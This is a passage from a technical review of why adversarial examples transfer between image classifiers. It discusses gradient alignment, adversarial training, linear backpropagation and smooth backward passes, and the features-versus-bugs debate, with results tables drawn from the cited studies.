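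Random forests have no gradient to align, yet adversarial examples built on most other models easily fooled them on the digits. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that called an image an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 9 otherwise. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Attacks limited by Euclidean length change nearly every pixel, so they are likely to cross such a threshold somewhere on each path through a tree. Forests were much more robust on the malware data, where the attack changed only a few features. High transfer to a forest therefore depended on how many features the attack changed and did not require a shared direction.

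In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) reported a correlation of 0.99 or higher between alignment, measured by cosine, and transfer for each of three attacks. They started with LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, and inserted autoencoders at up to three points to clean up perturbations. They made adversarial examples on the version with all three autoencoders and tested them on the six versions with one or two.

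However, the six versions behind the correlation fall into two groups. The three without an autoencoder at the input had cosines of 0.19 to 0.25 with the source, and the iterative attack fooled them 1% to 2% of the time. The three with an autoencoder had cosines of 0.65 to 0.77 and error rates of 19% to 23%, close to the attack's 27% success rate on the source. Two such groups produce a high correlation almost regardless of the pattern within each group, and all six versions share the same underlying network. The experiment shows that a large difference in alignment goes with a large difference in transfer.

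### Training networks to have parallel or perpendicular gradients

Correlations don't show whether alignment causes transfer, so Adam and colleagues controlled the alignment directly. They trained 16 pairs of LeNets on MNIST. Eight pairs were also trained to have gradients parallel to each other, and the other eight to have perpendicular gradients. They then built iterative adversarial examples on one network in each pair and tested them on the other. The median success rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones.

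This is the strongest evidence that alignment matters, because the two groups were designed to have different gradients. But the perturbation budget was 1.0, the whole range from black to white, so the rates are weak evidence about small perturbations. The success rate seems to count only examples that both networks put in the same wrong class, a stricter condition than ordinary transfer. Adam and colleagues also found that networks with larger gradients were easier to attack, and warned that differences in gradient size can distort such comparisons.

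The perpendicular pairs are also evidence against the 2014 argument that learning the same task leads to similar weights. Training on the same digits did not make the networks share a direction when another term in the training objective pushed them apart. Ordinary training has no such term, so the experiment does not show how closely two LeNets would align by default.

This seems to conflict with the ImageNet results, in which adversarial examples transferred even though the gradients were nearly perpendicular. The gradients may have become perpendicular for different reasons. In the ImageNet networks, local fluctuations may have lowered the cosine at each point while leaving the broader slopes in common. A penalty applied throughout training would have to remove the shared slope as well, but Adam and colleagues did not test this. They observed that perpendicular gradients give only limited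 protection, because an attacker who can alternate between two such networks may still find a perturbation that fools both.

### Adversarial training and the direction of vulnerability

Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its design or task, so it is another way to test whether the data alone determine the shared direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* contains the first such test. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on clean digits mixed with FGSM examples (ε = 0.25), which they continually regenerated against the current version of the network.

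| Examples built on | Error of the ordinary network | Error of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

The ordinary network misclassified examples built on the adversarially trained network less than half as often as examples built on itself. But networks that differed only in their random seeds had been almost as vulnerable to each other's examples as to their own. Adversarial training had therefore changed the vulnerable direction substantially, even though both networks learned the same digits. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the weights had also changed significantly, becoming more localised and easier to interpret.

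The adversarially trained network also had a slightly higher error rate on the ordinary network's examples (19.6%) than on its own (17.9%). If a network is locally linear, FGSM using its own gradient is the strongest attack within the perturbation budget, so no transferred example should beat it. The gap is under two points and could be chance, but a similar pattern proved important on ImageNet.

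Kurakin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on one-step adversarial examples, which protected them only against one-step attacks. Because multi-step attacks seemed to transfer poorly, the networks still looked safe from an attacker without access to their weights. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, found that such networks remained vulnerable to one-step examples built on other models. A network can lower its loss on its own one-step examples either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface close to each image so that its gradient no longer points in a harmful direction. In the second case, the attack is weaker but the network is still vulnerable. Examples built on another network do not depend on the bent gradient, so they expose the vulnerability.

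The remedy was to mix in adversarial examples built on other networks that had already finished training. The network in training cannot weaken these examples by distorting its own gradient. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, says the method relies on transfer, because examples from other models have to stand in for the worst perturbation of the model in training. ImageNet networks trained this way resisted one-step and multi-step examples from models not used in their training, and one of them won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which other teams' attacks had no access to the network. According to the review, such networks could still be fooled by an attack computed on the network itself that takes a small random step before computing the gradient.

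Training on adversarial examples from a few networks also protected against examples from other networks. This is indirect evidence that networks share adversarial directions, because the training would not have protected against those examples if each network's examples were specific to it.

### Which networks become alike

Two networks with the same design can have very different input gradients if they were trained by very different methods. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four ImageNet designs, two convolutional and two based on transformers. They reduced each input gradient to a map that marks each entry as positive, negative or too small to matter, then computed the cosine between the maps of two networks. The cosine was near zero between two ordinary networks and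 between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, but it was consistently positive between adversarially trained networks, even those with different designs.

This measurement differs from the raw gradient cosine of Liu and colleagues because it ignores the size of each entry above the threshold. The near-zero result for ordinary networks agrees with theirs, although it comes from newer network designs tested nearly ten years later.

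The transfer results followed the same pattern. The attack took ten steps with a small budget of 4/255. Examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three ordinary networks 1% to 4% of the time. Transfer rates between adversarially trained networks were also low, at 1% to 14%, because these networks are hard to fool. But those rates were 10% to 32% of the direct attack's success rate on the same target.

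Sharing an architecture did little by itself to make examples transfer. Examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and 5.6% transferred in the other direction. The robust network was also the better source on MNIST, and the untilted classifier was the best source among linear classifiers. With a budget of 16/255, examples built on an adversarially trained Swin transformer fooled the four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% on three networks for examples built on the ordinary ResNet-50. Wang, Zheng and colleagues caution that a budget this large may damage the image enough to cause errors without any shared direction. However, the examples from the ordinary ResNet-50 had the same budget and rarely transferred.

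Adversarially trained networks also tend to be the most nearly linear within the attack's budget. The linear explanation therefore best fits networks trained to resist attack, since they are both locally linear and alike. On the shared-plus-noise account, this is because adversarial training penalizes sensitivity to small fluctuations. As the fluctuations shrink, the slope that the data impose makes up more of the gradient.

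Wang, Zheng and colleagues saw the same thing in systems that answer questions about images. Adversarial examples built on CLIP, a widely used image encoder, almost never worked on systems that used one of three adversarially trained encoders instead (0% to 0.6%). Examples built on one of these three worked on the others 43% to 91% as often as a direct attack did. The three encoders are weaker evidence about separately trained networks, because they all began as copies of CLIP and were then trained further. But their common origin cannot fully explain the transfer between them, since examples built on CLIP almost never transferred to them.

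*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* separates the effects of network design, pretraining and data by varying all three independently. Rafael Mamede and colleagues combined six network designs ("backbones") with two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet or on face recognition, and five sets of manipulated images. This gave 60 networks that classify a face as real or manipulated. They built adversarial examples on every detector with a budget of 8/255 and compared pairs of detectors that shared one property with pairs that did not, holding the other properties fixed.

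They used both AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, and CW-EOT, which optimises the average result over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the transfer success rate.

| Property shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
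| Same training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The 2014 explanation attributes what models share mainly to their training data and gives little role to their design. Under AutoAttack, transfer depended most on the exact backbone and least on the training data. Under CW-EOT, the data and the pretraining mattered most, which is closer to what the explanation predicts. CW-EOT also transferred better overall, with an average success rate of 19.5%, compared with 7.2% for AutoAttack.

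This may be related to the averaged gradients of Wu and colleagues. An attack that has to work under many small changes to the image cannot rely on fine local detail, so it would tend to find the smoother component of the gradient that the data determine. AutoAttack does not have this constraint, so it can exploit detail that depends on the backbone. Mamede and colleagues similarly suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of alignment, but they did not measure gradients and trained each detector only once. Detectors with the same backbone and pretraining also presumably started from the same pretrained weights, so some of the similarity credited to the backbone may come from those weights.

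## Does making the source model more linear improve transfer?

To test the linear explanation, Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, made a trained source network more linear and checked whether its adversarial examples transferred better. They did, often by a wide margin. But the gain reverses when an attacker linearises too many layers, and a smooth backward pass that isn't linear does at least as well. These experiments support the claim that a network's exact gradient is a poor guide to other networks more strongly than the claim that networks are linear.

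### Removing ReLUs from a trained network

The source model was VGG-19, a convolutional network that classified 93.34% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Guo and colleagues deleted every ReLU in the last two of its five blocks of layers, so units there passed on negative values as well as positive ones. Because the earlier blocks kept their ReLUs, the network was still far from a linear function of the pixels, but its later part was a linear function of the features the earlier part computed.

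The altered network's accuracy fell because its trained weights no longer suited it. Guo and colleagues therefore trained it further and used it to make adversarial examples after different numbers of epochs (passes through the training images). They tested the examples on three newer designs, using only images that all the targets classified correctly, so the perturbations caused every error. The table shows the results for one target, a wide ResNet, with ε = 0.03 (about 8 brightness levels out of 255). The iterative attack took 100 steps of one brightness level each. The last row gives results for linear backpropagation (LinBP), a refinement explained below.

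| Gradient the attacker used | FGSM, error on VGG-19 | FGSM, error on wide ResNet | I-FGSM, error on VGG-19 | I-FGSM, error on wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-19 | 66.7% | 39.5% | 100.0% | 64.3% |
| ReLUs removed, no further training | 45.0% | 28.7% | 90.9% | 76.7% |
| ReLUs removed, best amount of further training | 82.3% | 55.4% | 99.7% | 91.4% |
| LinBP | 92.5% | 55.6% | 100.0% | 91.6% |

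Without further training, the altered network was a worse source than the original for FGSM but a better one for I-FGSM. After one epoch of further training, it was better for both. Transfer with I-FGSM peaked around epoch 80, just after a cut in the learning rate, and then declined, which Guo and colleagues attributed to overfitting. An attacker could not easily find that peak without testing examples on the target, so the third row is a best case.

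Adversarial examples from a network trained from scratch without those ReLUs eventually transferred about as well to the three newer designs, so the gain doesn't depend on inheriting the original's weights. When Guo and colleagues froze the early blocks during the further training, transfer rose at first and then dropped below that of the ordinary network, probably because the linear blocks alone had too little capacity to learn the task.

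Guo and colleagues concluded that the 2014 hypothesis was "partially verified", and "partially" seems right. The networks in the second and third rows have the same ReLUs removed, yet their I-FGSM rates differ by 15 points, so accuracy matters as well as linearity. Guo and colleagues reasoned that a more linear source with poor predictions has gradients unlike those of its targets. The result also fits poorly with the claim that ordinary networks are already nearly linear, because removing the ReLUs from a nearly linear network should have changed little.

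### Linear backpropagation

LinBP avoids the accuracy cost by leaving the network alone and changing only how the attacker computes the gradient. A network first computes its class scores in a forward pass. A backward pass then works out the input gradient, starting from the scores and ending at the pixels. For a network with d layers of weights, the gradient is

g = W₁M₁ W₂M₂ … W_{d−1}M_{d−1} W_d e.

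Here e holds the rate at which the loss changes with each class score, and Wᵢ holds the weights of layer i. Mᵢ is a mask with a 1 for each ReLU in layer i that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The backward pass multiplies from right to left, and each mask deletes whatever would have flowed through the units that are off. LinBP drops the masks from layer k onwards:

g_lin = W₁M₁ … W_{k−1}M_{k−1} W_k W_{k+1} … W_d e.

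The formula helps explain why the altered network did so badly with FGSM before further training. At the clean image, its gradient contains the same weights and masks as the LinBP gradient, apart from possible differences in the max-pooling layers. The main difference is e, which is computed from the ordinary network's predictions in LinBP and from the altered network's own poor predictions in FGSM. This difference probably accounts for most of the gap between 28.7% and 55.6%.

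A network with two pixels and two hidden units shows what dropping a mask does. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the sum of the two outputs:

- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)
- ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.9)

At the image (0.5, 0.5), the first unit's input is 0.2 and the second's is −0.1, so only the first is on and the sum is 0.2. The ordinary gradient is (1, 1). LinBP also adds the second unit's weights, giving (1, 1) + (1, −3) = (2, −2). With ε = 0.1, ordinary FGSM moves to (0.6, 0.6), where the sum is 0.4. The LinBP version moves to (0.6, 0.4), where the first unit still contributes 0.2 and the second, now on, contributes 0.3, so the sum is 0.5.

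Suppose a target has learned the same weights but a threshold of 1.1 instead of 0.9. Its second unit is already on at the clean image. The ordinary perturbation raises its sum from 0.3 to 0.4, and the LinBP perturbation raises it to 0.7. Two networks with identical weights can therefore have different gradients at the same image because different units are on.

LinBP can also do worse than ordinary FGSM. If the second unit's threshold term were 0 instead of 0.9, its input would be −1, and a step of 0.1 per pixel could not switch it on. The LinBP step would then leave the sum at 0.2, while FGSM would raise it to 0.4.

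LinBP also fooled VGG-19 itself more often than the true gradient did (92.5% against 66.7% with one step). No method could outperform the true gradient on a locally linear network, so this is evidence that VGG-19 is not locally linear at ε = 0.03.

### Residual networks and ImageNet

In a residual network, each block adds its output to a copy of its input, which travels along a skip connection. The backward pass through a block multiplies by

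1 + W₁M W₂,

where the 1 comes from the skip connection and W₁ and W₂ are the block's two sets of weights. In late layers most ReLUs are off. Dropping M can therefore make the second term much larger than it was, so that the skip connection contributes a smaller share of the gradient. An earlier attack, the skip gradient method, had improved transfer by doing the opposite. Guo and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the new term by a factor α, the size of W₁MW₂ divided by the size of W₁W₂. If those sizes are 0.3 and 1.5, α is 0.2. The block's term then keeps its original size of 0.3 and only its direction changes.

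They applied this to the last eight blocks of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and attacked five other convolutional networks. The table shows the average error rates of those five networks, with 300 steps for the iterative attack.

| Budget ε | FGSM | FGSM with LinBP | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 26.2% | 28.6% | 22.2% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 36.1% | 39.5% | 38.6% | 75.5% |
| 0.1 | 56.0% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 96.9% |

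LinBP added 24 to 37 points to the iterative attack but only 2 to 4 points to single-step FGSM. This is evidence against the idea that LinBP uncovers a linear function that the networks share, since one step would be enough to exploit such a function. The benefit on ImageNet comes almost entirely from recomputing the modified gradient at each step.

LinBP also did little to help targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong class, transfer between networks. With a budget of 16/255, targeted examples built on ResNet-50 succeeded on the other networks 0.23% of the time with an ordinary iterative attack and 6.74% with LinBP. With Inception v3 as the source, LinBP raised the rate only from 0.14% to 0.33%. It also cut the attack's success on Inception v3 itself from nearly 100% to about 4%, so the modified gradient usually failed to move the source's prediction to the chosen class.

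### Linear, smooth or just less sparse?

A ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1 when the unit switches on. LinBP replaces it with a constant 1, which is linear and also removes the jump. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, suspected that the second property was the important one. They kept the ordinary forward pass, as LinBP does, but in the backward pass gave each unit the derivative of a softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

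1/(1 + e^(−βz)),

where z is the unit's input. The derivative rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A large β makes it almost the same as the ReLU's, and a β near zero makes it almost constant, as in LinBP.

In the two-unit example, with β = 5, the second unit gets a weight of 0.38 when its input is −0.1 and 0.007 when its input is −1. The attacker therefore takes the LinBP step in the first case and the ordinary step in the second, and each is the better step for that case.

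Zhang, Benz and colleagues built I-FGSM examples on an ImageNet VGG-19, changing the backward pass for different numbers of ReLUs. The table shows average error rates on six other networks.

| ReLUs changed | LinBP | Softplus derivative (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 41.6% |
| 7 | 43.0% | 45.8% |
| 9 | 23.7% | 46.3% |
| 15 | 17.5% | 54.6% |

All the individual rates are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 images, so the small differences may be chance. The drop for LinBP is too large to be chance, since with 15 ReLUs changed it transferred less than half as well as the ordinary gradient. Apart from max-pooling, dropping every ReLU mask gives the gradient of a linear model whose weights are the product of the network's weight matrices. This was the most linear source in the experiment, and it transferred worst. But training a linear classifier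 on the same data would produce a different model, so the result doesn't directly test the reference linear classifier of 2014.

On ResNet-50 with ε = 0.03, the average error rate on five targets was 32.0% for the ordinary gradient, 56.4% for LinBP and 66.4% for the softplus version. Without the rescaling factor α, the rate fell to 31.0% for LinBP and 59.6% for the softplus version. Much of LinBP's gain on residual networks therefore depends on how the attacker balances the skip connections.

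Zhang, Benz and colleagues concluded that the success of LinBP does not support the linearity hypothesis. That seems right for the strong hypothesis, but smoothness and linearity are less distinct than they suggested. A softplus with β = 0.5 has a derivative of 0.27 at −2 and 0.73 at 2, so it lies between a ReLU and a straight line, and replacing a ReLU with it also makes the backward pass more linear. Smoothness alone cannot explain LinBP's success either, because a constant derivative is perfectly smooth and still failed when they applied it to most of the network.

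A third possibility is that the masks delete too much. *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Tong and He, 2023) tested this in two ways on ResNet-50, using a momentum attack with a budget of 8/255.

First they deleted extra gradient entries at random partway through the network. The error rate on DenseNet fell from 51.3% to 49.5% when they deleted half of the entries and to 39.8% when they deleted 90%. They took this as support for their view, but the effect is small until nearly all the entries are gone, so sparse gradients alone do not seem to do much harm. Random deletions probably average out over many units and steps, whereas ReLU masks consistently delete the entries for units that are off.

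They then changed a random share of the zeros in the ReLU derivative to ones. Restoring half of them raised the error rate on DenseNet from 51.3% to 60.7%, and restoring all of them, which amounts to LinBP, raised it to 60.4%. The attacker therefore gets the full benefit from a backward pass that is neither fully linear nor smooth, as long as some gradient passes through inactive units.

Their own attack, BPA, uses the derivative of the SiLU, another rounded ReLU. It also replaces the derivative of max-pooling layers, which normally passes gradient only to the largest value in each small window. The figures below are averages over nine ImageNet target models, three of them adversarially trained.

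| Backward pass on ResNet-50 (PGD, ε = 8/255) | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.6% |
| LinBP | 29.3% |
| SiLU derivative for ReLUs only | 31.0% |
| SiLU derivative and softened max-pooling (BPA) | 37.1% |

With VGG-19 as the source, LinBP raised the average only from 14.1% to 15.1%, while BPA reached 29.3%. This may be partly because LinBP does not change VGG-19's five max-pooling layers. Wang, Tong and He accept that making a network more linear improves transfer but say that this "is not optimal".

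Their results also suggest that LinBP and gradient averaging overlap. On ResNet-50, LinBP added 11.7 points to the plain iterative attack but only 4.0 points to VMI-FGSM, which already averages gradients. If LinBP did something that averaging could not, the two gains should have been closer. This fits the view that a network's gradient combines a slope shared across models with local fluctuations that hide it. The fluctuations likely come in part from which units happen to be active at a given image, and both methods reduce that influence.

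### Why an inexact gradient can work better

LinBP may also help because it is a better way to climb the source's own loss. Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, studied a network with one hidden layer of random weights. They fixed an ideal adversarial example x* and defined the loss as half the squared distance between the network's output at the current image x and its output at x*. The attacker moves x to reduce this loss. Averaged over the random weights, the ordinary gradient is

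(n/2)(x − x*) + (n/2π)(θx* − (‖x*‖/‖x‖) sin θ · x),

where n is the number of hidden units and θ is the angle between x and x*. The second term arises because the masks at x and x* differ. The LinBP gradient, on average, is just the first term, so a step against it heads straight for x*. Li and colleagues proved that after any number of sufficiently small steps, LinBP is on average at least as close to x* as the ordinary attack.

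LinBP also helped I-FGSM fool the source model itself. On CIFAR-10, with five steps and ε = 0.05, the attack fooled VGG-16 71.4% of the time with ordinary gradients and 97.8% of the time with LinBP. After 500 steps both versions succeeded every time, so LinBP mainly reduced the number of steps needed.

The theorem concerns a single random network, so it does not address transfer to a second one. Raising the loss faster also cannot explain all of the improvement in transfer. In Guo and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the ordinary attack ran for 300 steps and fooled ResNet-50 every time, but LinBP still doubled the transfer rate at ε = 0.03.

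### Source models trained to be smooth

An attacker can also train the source differently and use its true gradient. Earlier work found that adversarial training with a very small budget makes a network a better source, but a large budget makes it a worse one. The decline at large budgets is a problem for the linear explanation, because networks trained with larger budgets are usually closer to linear around each image.

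Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explained the pattern as a trade-off between the source model's smoothness, measured by the largest curvature of the loss at each image, and the alignment of its gradients with the target's. These correspond closely to the two parts of the linear explanation, local linearity and similarity between models. The researchers proved a lower bound on transfer that rises as the source's curvature falls and as alignment increases. The bound uses the worst alignment over all images, so it is probably too pessimistic to predict actual transfer rates.

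They trained sources with a range of budgets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. As the budget grew, curvature fell steeply at first and then levelled off because the networks were already very smooth, while alignment with ordinary networks declined steadily. As these trends would suggest, transfer improved while the gain in smoothness was large and worsened once only the loss of alignment remained. They suggested that alignment falls because adversarial images lie away from natural ones, so the source in effect learns from different data than its targets.

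To check this, they changed the training data in other ways. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, and label smoothing trains the network to predict each label with slightly less than full confidence. Both reduced alignment. They also tried penalties that leave the data unchanged, including a Jacobian penalty, which limits how fast the class scores can change with the pixels, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly. The table shows how often adversarial examples built on each source model fooled an ordinary VGG-16, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

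| Training of the source | CIFAR-10 (source ResNet-18) | ImageNette (source ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 28.7% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 20.7% |
| Label smoothing | 44.8% | 13.2% |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 52.1% |
| Jacobian penalty | 91.3% | 68.5% |
| SAM | 94.1% | 58.7% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 96.6% | 76.6% |

Label smoothing made the loss smoother on both datasets but sharply reduced transfer, so a smoother source model is not enough if its gradients are poorly aligned with those of other networks. SAM makes networks less smooth than the Jacobian penalty does but keeps their gradients better aligned with those of other networks, and it produced the better source model on CIFAR-10. Combining SAM with the Jacobian penalty worked best.

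These results support a modest version of the linear explanation, in which reducing the source model's curvature helps an attacker when the source also resembles the target. A source can gain one of these properties while losing some of the other. Changing how the source is trained can improve transfer as much as changing its backward pass, without removing any ReLUs.

### Where linear backpropagation stands now

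LinBP is no longer among the strongest attacks. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that it substantially outperforms plain attacks on convolutional networks, but that later methods such as BPA, which change the source model's gradients or training in other ways, do better. They also found that attacks that succeed against ordinary networks do not always succeed against defended ones.

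It is less clear whether LinBP helps with transformers. Guo and colleagues tested it only against convolutional targets on ImageNet, so their results do not show whether it narrows the large gap in transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. LinBP also suits transformer source models poorly, because most of them have no max-pooling layers and use GELU units, which are already smooth. Wang, Tong and He list the same limitation for BPA.

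Attacks on transformers therefore change other parts of the source, such as its attention, the mechanism that weights image patches against one another. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) changes the forward pass, which LinBP leaves untouched. With the transformer ViT-B as the source, the attack succeeded 70.8% of the time on average against five defences, compared with 46.5% for a plain momentum attack and 65.1% for the best of three other methods that modify the source. It also outperformed those methods against ordinary convolutional and transformer targets.

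## What do models share that linearity does not explain?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models learn similar weights because they generalise, but did not explain which weights generalisation determines. Tanay and Griffin showed that accurate models can differ in many of their weights. Later work has proposed that models learn the same faint but real patterns in the data, or that their decision boundaries lie close together. Neither idea requires the models to be linear.

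### Faint patterns that predict the class

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that a classifier uses anything that helps it predict the label, whether or not a person would notice it. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker changes every image as harmfully as the budget allows. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

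Suppose a weighted sum of pixels averages 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01 within each class. Its sign gives the right answer 84% of the time. Let y be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let f(x) be the sum divided by its standard deviation over both classes. The average of y · f(x) is 0.71, but an attacker who can shift the sum by 0.02 toward the wrong class lowers it to −0.71. Another sum, with class averages of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class, is just as accurate, but the same shift lowers its average y · f(x) only from 0.71 to 0.69. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor the second sum.

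On this account, adversarial examples transfer because the faint patterns are in the data. Two networks trained on separate samples are likely to learn the same patterns, so a perturbation that adds the dog pattern to a photograph of a cat misleads both.

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a case in which the data fix the weights exactly. The two classes are normally distributed with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier is then linear, with weights

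w = Σ⁻¹μ.

If the inputs vary independently, the best classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance. An input with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 gets a weight of 1, while one with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01 gets a weight of 100. Any method that finds the best classifier will learn the large weight on the fragile second input, which supports the 2014 claim that generalising models learn similar weights. The formula also fits Tanay and Griffin's objection, since it does not determine a weight for a direction in which the data do not vary, so models can differ in the weights they learn there.

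Adversarial training replaces Σ in this formula, under a slight simplification of the problem, with

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. With λ = 100, the two weights in the example become 0.98 and 0.90, so the classifier no longer leans on the fragile input.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

To test whether networks use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They chose a wrong class t for each training image and altered the image with a targeted attack so that the network would classify it as t. They limited each alteration to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, which typically changes each pixel value by about 2 brightness levels out of 255. They relabelled each altered image as t, so nearly every label looks wrong to a person, and trained a new network on these images alone.

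In one version they chose t at random. In the other, t was always the next class in the list, so they labeled every cat "deer". They tested the new networks on ordinary images with correct labels, and repeated the experiment on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups of animals.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
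| Altered images, random wrong label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class version is the stricter test because the visible content of each image points to the wrong answer. A network that relied on that content would call an ordinary cat a deer. The new network gave the next class for only 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the true class for 43.7%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Presumably the perturbations towards "deer" contained patterns also found in real photographs of deer, and the network learned to connect those patterns with the label.

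A control supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues built the altered images on an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on faint patterns, the new network gave the true answer 5.8% of the time and the shifted one 65.5%. But with random labels, the control still reached 25.2%. Some visible traces of class t probably leak into the altered images and may account for part of the 63.3%.

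Ilyas and colleagues argued that their results contradict theories that adversarial examples result from overfitting. A quirk that one network learned from its own training sample should not help another network classify new images.

To connect the experiment to transfer, they trained five network designs on the next-class images built with ResNet-50. The better a design then did on the ordinary test set, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples, whether targeted or not, fooled a normally trained network of that design. The result fits the theory, but it covers only five designs, and a design that resembles ResNet-50 might do better on both measures for other reasons.

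The theory fits less well with the finding that adversarial examples often transfer better when they come from adversarially trained networks, which use fewer non-robust features. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes this to the features these networks keep, which correspond to visible parts of objects. Many models use these features, so perturbing them affects many targets. Networks may therefore share both robust and non-robust features, and an attacker with a large enough perturbation budget can exploit either.

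### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples carry no pattern that another network can learn. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built them by searching for weaknesses that only one network has. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the source f, plus ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. For an image x with true class y and a chosen wrong class t, his attack takes small steps that reduce

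L(f, x, t) + the average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where L is the loss. The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one. He then tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack, counting a transfer only if it gave class t. He also repeated the relabelling experiment, with the next class as the label.

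| Attack and budget | Fooled the source | Transferred to a new network | Trained on the examples: true answers | Trained on the examples: shifted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum norm 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

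Nakkiran's examples fooled the source network almost every time but hardly ever fooled the new network. A network trained on them learned only to match the visible content to its shifted labels. So a network has many weaknesses of its own besides those it shares with other networks, and ordinary gradient attacks happen to find the shared ones.

He also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But after a ResNet-18 had fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, and became fragile later as it bent its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels.

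Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They also argued that the counterexample strengthens their explanation of transfer, because removing transferability also removed the learnable patterns. Nakkiran's examples fell on the trend line that Ilyas and colleagues had found for the five designs.

That reply seems right about transfer. Their argument that networks trained on relabelled images learn the faint patterns more than the visible content is weaker. It held in their own experiment, but with Nakkiran's ordinary maximum-norm attack the networks favoured the visible content, 40.4% to 23.7%.

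How often an attack exploits weaknesses that models share depends on its budget. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged their outputs. They call an example an adversarial bug if this average hardly moves between the clean and the altered image, compared with the typical gap between real images of the two classes. On a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, a sizable share of successful examples were bugs at small budgets, but beyond a certain budget most used features that the copies shared.

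Their measure is a measure of transfer, so it cannot independently show that features cause transfer. Crawford and colleagues also ran a more informative check, in which they randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images, as they had done with the training images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong class 95.1% of the time, while examples built with Nakkiran's method returned to the correct class 85.7% of the time. The weaknesses that transfer therefore also survive small changes to the image, as a real pattern in the data should.

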